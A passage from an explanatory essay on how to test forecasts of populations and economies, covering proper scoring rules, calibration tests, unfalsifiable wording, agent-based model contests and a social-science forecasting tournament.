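The last part does not depend on the announcement, and the first part is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so forecasters do best by announcing exactly what they believe. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. The absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome is not a proper scoring rule, because it rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who believes 70% and announces 70% expects an average difference of 0.42, but announcing 100% reduces it to 0.30.

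Ranges have a proper score too. For a range that should contain the outcome 80% of the time, it is

score = width of range + 10 × distance by which the outcome falls outside it

Suppose spending grows by 2.5%.

| Stated 80% range | Width | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 3% | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1.8% to 2.2% | 0.4 | 3 | 3.4 |
| −3% to 7% | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The factor of 10 means that forecasters get the best expected score by giving an honest 80% range. Moving the upper end up by 0.1 points always adds 0.1 to the score, but removes 1 point of penalty if the outcome lies well above the range. The move therefore lowers the expected score only if the chance of an outcome above the range is more than 10%. The same holds at the lower end, so the best range leaves a 10% chance on each side. For other ranges the factor is 2 divided by the share of outcomes that should fall outside, so for a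 90% range it is 20.

### A test with twenty forecasts

Suppose a forecaster publishes 20 ranges for 20 independent cases and gives each an 80% chance of containing the outcome. About 16 should do so. If only 12 do, the forecaster may have been unlucky or overconfident. The probability that a calibrated forecaster gets exactly *k* hits is

(number of ways to choose *k* cases from 20) × 0.8^*k* × 0.2^(20 − *k*)

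Adding this up for every *k* from 0 to 12 gives 3.2%, so a calibrated forecaster would get 12 hits or fewer only about once in 31 attempts. Anyone who had agreed beforehand to reject the forecaster's claim in that case would now reject it.

Making the rule stricter or looser reduces one of the two mistakes but increases the other. The last column below is for an overconfident forecaster, whose "80%" ranges contain the outcome only 60% of the time.

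| Reject the claim if the number of hits is at most | Chance of rejecting a calibrated forecaster | Chance of rejecting an overconfident one |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 8.7% | 75% |
| 12 | 3.2% | 58% |
| 11 | 1.0% | 40% |

Even after 20 cases, the rule of 12 misses more than two in five forecasters who are this overconfident. With 100 cases, a calibrated forecaster would average 80 hits, give or take about 4, and the overconfident one about 60, so almost any sensible rule would tell them apart.

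An economist who forecasts next year's consumer spending once a year needs 20 years to collect 20 cases, and may have changed models or retired by then.

Forecasting several countries at once adds less evidence than the number of countries suggests, because their errors are correlated. If the average correlation is *r*, *N* countries count as about *N* ÷ [1 + (*N* − 1)*r*] independent ones, by the same arithmetic that limits how far household differences cancel out. If *r* is 0.3, the 38 countries of the OECD count as about three, and collecting the equivalent of twenty independent cases would take between six and seven years of annual forecasts.

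The test also fails to reject some useless forecasts. A forecaster who says every year that spending growth will lie between −50% and +50% will never be rejected for too few hits, but tells a retailer nothing useful. A second rule against too many hits would reject this forecaster, since a calibrated one gets all 20 right only about 1% of the time. It would not reject one who gives that range in four years out of five and an absurd range, such as growth of 300% to 301%, in the fifth. Those ranges contain the outcome 80% of the time, as promised, but are useless every year. The range score penalises them heavily because it counts width.

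A more sensible forecaster could publish the same range every year, chosen to cover 80% of past growth rates. This is honest and often well calibrated, and it is the natural baseline for judging other ranges. A forecaster who claims to know more should be able to give narrower ranges that contain the actual growth rate at least as often.

### How forecasts avoid refutation

A forecast can't be scored if it is worded so that nobody can tell whether it came true. The table gives three common cases, each with a reworded version that could be proved wrong.

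| Problem | Forecast that can hardly fail | Forecast that can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Vague terms | Households will become more cautious | Households will save more than 6% of after-tax income in the second quarter of 2027 |
| No date | Another crash is coming | Share prices will fall by at least 20% before the end of 2027 |
| "Other things equal" | Other things equal, spending will rise | If unemployment stays below 5%, spending will grow by 1% to 3% next year |

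Farmer expects more financial crashes but does not say when, so a period without one would not prove him wrong. However, a forecast can be specific without giving a number. Any fall in spending next year would disprove the forecast "Spending will not fall next year", and Hayek's pattern predictions can also be proved wrong if they exclude some patterns.

Economists often want to isolate one cause, so they add a clause such as "other things equal". But other things are never equal in a real economy, so the statement is never tested. Forecasters can avoid this by naming measurable conditions in advance, as the study of the Pamplona crowd did. If unemployment then rises to 7%, the forecast in the table does not apply and counts as neither right nor wrong. A forecast whose conditions fail in most years therefore predicts very little.

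Forecasters can also blame a miss on an unforeseen shock. The explanation may be true, as it was for forecasts of 2020 made in 2019. But every year contains some surprise, and a forecaster who looks for one only after a miss will usually find it, as Jaraiz did for each of nine years in Germany. Forecasters should look equally hard after a success. If a strike or a jump in the oil price excuses a forecast that was too high, it should also cast doubt on one that turned out right in a year with a similar shock. Scoring every forecast, including those for years with shocks, avoids this argument and is reasonable because users of the forecasts have to live through the shocks too.

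A model with enough adjustable settings can fit any past record. For example, a smooth curve with nine adjustable settings can pass exactly through the nine yearly growth rates of American consumer spending from 2016 to 2024. Extending the curve by one year gives an impossible fall of about 1,450% in 2025. Petropoulos and colleagues note that simple methods are less prone to this kind of overfitting than complex ones.

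Past data may also lack the cases that matter most. In a toy economy, each household might spend or save next month depending on what it and its two neighbours are doing now. There are eight combinations, and to know the rule, a modeller must learn what follows each one. If two of them never occurred in the past, four different rules fit the data, and their predictions differ as soon as one of the missing combinations appears. A national lockdown was a missing case of this kind for a model of spending fitted to data up to 2019.

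Modellers try to guard against overfitting by keeping part of the data out of the tuning, as Wiese and colleagues did. This check is useful but weaker than a true forecast, because the modeller already knows roughly what happened in those years, can adjust the model if it does badly, and is more likely to publish if it does well. In 1983 the economists Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff showed that a model can fit past data well and still forecast badly. They re-estimated the leading exchange-rate models with each new month of data and found that the models forecast no better than assuming no change, even when given the actual later values of the other economic variables they relied on.

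Picking out a forecaster after the results are known can make a record look impressive, even if every forecast was precise. Suppose 1,024 people each toss a coin every year to guess whether growth will be above or below its usual rate. After ten years, on average, one of them will have been right every time. Newspapers may well interview that person, but the record is no evidence of skill unless somebody picked out the same person at the start.

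### Physical theories need extra assumptions too

Physicists do not abandon a theory at the first failure either. By the 1840s the planet Uranus had strayed from the path that astronomers had calculated from Newton's laws. They kept the laws and questioned their assumption that they knew of every large planet. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unknown planet would have to be, and in 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within about one degree of that position. Le Verrier later tried to explain a small drift in Mercury's orbit the same way, by proposing a planet closer to the Sun, but nobody ever found it. Einstein explained the drift in 1915 with a new theory of gravity.

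Any prediction depends on assumptions besides the theory, for example that the instruments work and that nothing else is interfering, so a failed prediction shows only that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is wrong. Popper accepted extra assumptions that made a theory easier to refute, and objected to those that only protected it from refutation. Le Verrier's hypothetical planets met this standard because astronomers knew where to look for them.

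When an experiment can be repeated under controlled conditions, it is much harder to keep blaming a failed prediction on an extra assumption. In 2011 physicists on the OPERA experiment in Italy reported that neutrinos, which are nearly massless particles, had arrived from Switzerland about 60 billionths of a second sooner than light would have. Either relativity was wrong or the equipment was faulty. The team found a loose fibre-optic cable. This explanation could be tested by repeating the measurement, and within a year several experiments had timed neutrinos over the same route and found that they did not travel faster than light.

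Popper later interpreted probabilities as objective properties of experimental set-ups, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. Physicists can rebuild a set-up, change one part and measure again, but nobody can rerun the American economy of January 2020 without the pandemic. An economist who blames the pandemic for a missed forecast is surely right, but for smaller shocks nobody can check directly how much of the error they caused.

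When economists blame a wrong forecast on a shock, they can test that explanation by adding the shock to the unchanged model and checking whether the error disappears. Hommes and Poledna did this with the collapse in exports in 2008–2009. This is better than just asserting that the shock was to blame, though the modeller chooses which shocks to add.

### A cancelled contest and a call for successes

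Researchers who build agent-based models have tried to organise tests of their own. The European Social Simulation Association (ESSA, 2018) invited members to forecast which parties would form a government after Sweden's election of 9 September 2018, and whether that government would have a majority. Entrants had to use an agent-based model, public data and open-source code, and give each outcome a probability. Other members would each have 20 tokens to place on the models they trusted. One winner would be the model with the most tokens, and another the model that had given the actual outcome the highest probability.

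The contest met most of the requirements for a fair test, but its second prize did not use a proper scoring rule. Suppose two modellers both believe that one coalition has a 60% chance of taking office. If one announces 60% and the other 100%, the second wins whenever that coalition takes office and loses nothing by exaggerating, since only first place is rewarded. Gary Polhill, one of the organisers, had to cancel the contest before the test took place. In his post *Why the social simulation community should tackle prediction* (2018), he urged his colleagues to take forecasting seriously.

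The following year, in *Predicting Social Systems* (2019), Polhill, Bruce Edmonds and David Hales asked for documented cases in which a simulation had predicted some aspect of a complex social system. The online follow-up reported only one candidate, which turned out to explain existing data. A first search of the literature had found no convincing case of "prediction-before-the-fact". The COVID-19 models of the time did not change this conclusion, because many of their builders denied that they were forecasting. The models also had no good record yet and kept changing to fit the latest data.

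Explaining known data can be valuable. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona describe a model Barbara Bergmann built in 1974 that reproduced American economic statistics from 1967 to 1970. They also describe a recent use of the Austrian model to explain Canada's inflation after the pandemic. In that model, Canadian prices rose because of higher input costs at first, then people's expectations, and then demand from other firms. This explanation may be correct, but fitting a past episode does not expose a model to the same risk of being proved wrong as a forecast does.

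Gao, Wang and colleagues have published agent-based forecasts before elections since 2016. In *Forecasting elections with agent-based modeling* (2022), they simulated voters who matched the real electorate in age, education and other traits. They used no polls and kept only models that reproduced past results to within 2.5 points. Two days before Taiwan's 2020 election, they published forecasts from two sets of models, and both came within one point of the winner's 57.1% share.

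Their American forecasts that November were right about the winner in all six states they covered, including Michigan and Pennsylvania, which had changed sides since 2016. But Donald Trump's share of the vote was above the top of the forecast range in every state, and the ranges were only two to three points wide.

| State | Stated range for Trump's share | Actual share | Trump's share in 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
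| Michigan | 44.1–46.8% | 48.7% | 50.1% |
| Ohio | 49.5–52.0% | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| Pennsylvania | 46.7–49.3% | 49.5% | 50.4% |
| Indiana | 50.4–52.9% | 58.2% | 60.1% |
| West Virginia | 60.7–62.7% | 69.8% | 72.2% |
| Missouri | 54.5–56.7% | 57.9% | 59.8% |

The shares leave out minor candidates, and the ranges come from the first of two sets of models. The central forecasts missed by 4.2 points on average. Repeating the 2016 shares would have missed by about 1.5 points, but would have picked the wrong winner in Michigan and Pennsylvania. Readers could fairly reach opposite verdicts depending on whether they cared about the winner or the vote share. The model evidently made one error that affected every state, so the six misses are not independent.

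Gao and colleagues deserve credit for publishing ranges that could be proved wrong. They say they had the results about two months earlier and held them back to avoid influencing voters. That is a reasonable precaution, but outsiders can verify only that the forecast was made two days before the vote.

Modellers have drawn different lessons from this record. Edmonds (2023), in *The practice and rhetoric of prediction*, recommends that they avoid suggesting their models can predict until others have verified this repeatedly and independently. He blames the gap between rhetoric and results on the wish to claim predictive power for systems that are extremely difficult to predict. Chattoe-Brown (2022), in *Is Agent-Based Modelling the Future of Prediction?*, is more hopeful, arguing that agent-based models give social scientists a coherent framework for making predictions. Elsenbroich (2022)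 argues that models driven by data alone can predict well in a stable world, but that predicting a changing one also requires theory about causes. Elsenbroich would use simulations to explore possible futures instead of expecting a particular one.

### Social scientists against simple rules

The largest scored test of social scientists' forecasts so far took place in the first year of the pandemic. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reports two tournaments on 12 monthly measures of American society, including life satisfaction, support for each main party, political polarisation, and racial and gender bias. In May 2020, 86 teams received 39 months of past data and forecast the next 12 months. In November, 120 teams forecast the remaining six months with newer data. The organisers registered every forecast publicly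 and set the scoring rules in advance.

They compared the teams' forecasts with those from three simple rules: the historical average, a random walk and a straight-line trend. In the first tournament, they also asked 802 members of the public to make the same forecasts.

| Result | First tournament | Second tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Measures on which the teams clearly beat all three rules | 1 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
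| Measures on which at least one rule did as well or better | 11 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Measures on which the teams clearly beat the public | 4 of 12 | not tested |

In the second tournament, the straight-line trend had about half the error of the teams' forecasts on political polarisation. Even among the five best forecasts for each measure, a simple trend did better roughly half the time.

About 40% of the forecasts relied only on theory or intuition, and these were less accurate than forecasts based on past data. Simpler statistical models were more accurate than complex ones. Teams with a member who had published research on the topic did slightly better, but teams' confidence in their forecasts was unrelated to accuracy.

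New information also helped. People who entered both tournaments had an average error score of 2.54 on their May 2020 forecasts for November 2020 to April 2021, and 1.99 when they forecast the same period with six more months of data. A score of 1 equals the typical error of a no-change forecast one month ahead in the calm years before the pandemic, so both scores are poor by that standard.

The pandemic is the main reason for caution about these findings. Teams started from recent values just as several measures jumped, and their errors were larger in the first six months than in the last six, when some of the measures drifted back. The teams might do better in ordinary times. The organisers replied that they had chosen measures for which scientists already had theories about the effects of disease and isolation, so the pandemic should have been a chance to show that those theories were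 useful.

Other limitations are smaller. The teams volunteered and had no money at stake. Some of the measures were rough, such as life satisfaction estimated from Twitter posts. But poor measurement does not explain the pattern of errors, because party support had some of the best data and was among the hardest measures to forecast. None of the 12 measures was economic, so the results provide little evidence about consumer spending, where professional forecasters have a mixed record against simple rules.

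### Does failed precision discredit social forecasting?

Critics can build a strong case from these results. Some advocates promised predictions like those of physics, a bold and testable claim, and the forecasts have missed by far more than physical ones do. A forecaster who responds by widening the range until it covers every miss makes the claim harder to disprove but less informative. The experts' theories have often not measurably improved on a straight-line forecast. On this view, a finance ministry should use that simple method, save the money and stop presenting the output of large simulations as knowledge.

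Defenders can reply that an imprecise forecast can still be tested. Weather forecasts are imprecise but count as scientific because meteorologists publish their errors and compare them with a baseline. A forecast that gives spending growth an 80% chance of lying between 1% and 3% treats most conceivable outcomes as unlikely, and it would have missed in both 2020 and 2021. The tournament in which social scientists did badly was also a successful test, because poor forecasts failed publicly under rules that everyone knew beforehand.

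The critics have refuted the claim that populations can be predicted as precisely as physical systems, but the defenders are right that a modest forecast with a stated range can be proved wrong, and many have been. These forecasts take much longer to test than weather forecasts. Monthly forecasts of spending could supply 20 test cases in under two years, but governments have more need of forecasts a year ahead.

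A good record is also better evidence of the forecaster's skill than of the theory behind the forecasts. Jaraiz points out that his model of Austria and the much larger one built by Poledna and colleagues gave competitive forecasts of GDP, although the larger one takes roughly 183,000 times as many simulation steps and its people and firms follow quite different rules. He concludes that the accuracy comes from the table both models share, which lists what industries buy from one another. But in ordinary years, a rule of "always 2%" did as well as his model without using the table. Only cases in which the models disagree with each other and with the 2% rule can show which account of behaviour is correct, or whether either contributed to the accuracy.

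### Questions to ask of a population forecast

- What exactly will happen, where and by when? For economic figures, the forecaster should also name the official release that will settle the matter, because a revision can be larger than the error.
- How wide is the range, and how often should it contain the outcome?
- What would a simple rule give? If it gives nearly the same figure, even a perfect result is weak evidence of skill.
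- Which result would the forecaster accept as a failure, and did he or she say so beforehand?
- On what conditions does the forecast depend, and can an outsider check them?
- Did the forecaster publish earlier forecasts before the events, or fit them to known results? A language model may have read about the outcome in its training text.
- How many independent cases does the record contain, and does it include the misses? Somebody other than the forecaster should be keeping the list.
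- Has the method changed since it earned that record? If a bank replaced its model last year, the previous 20 years are evidence about the old model.
- Does the record include a year like the one the user is worried about? A retailer planning for a recession learns little from ten accurate forecasts of steady growth.
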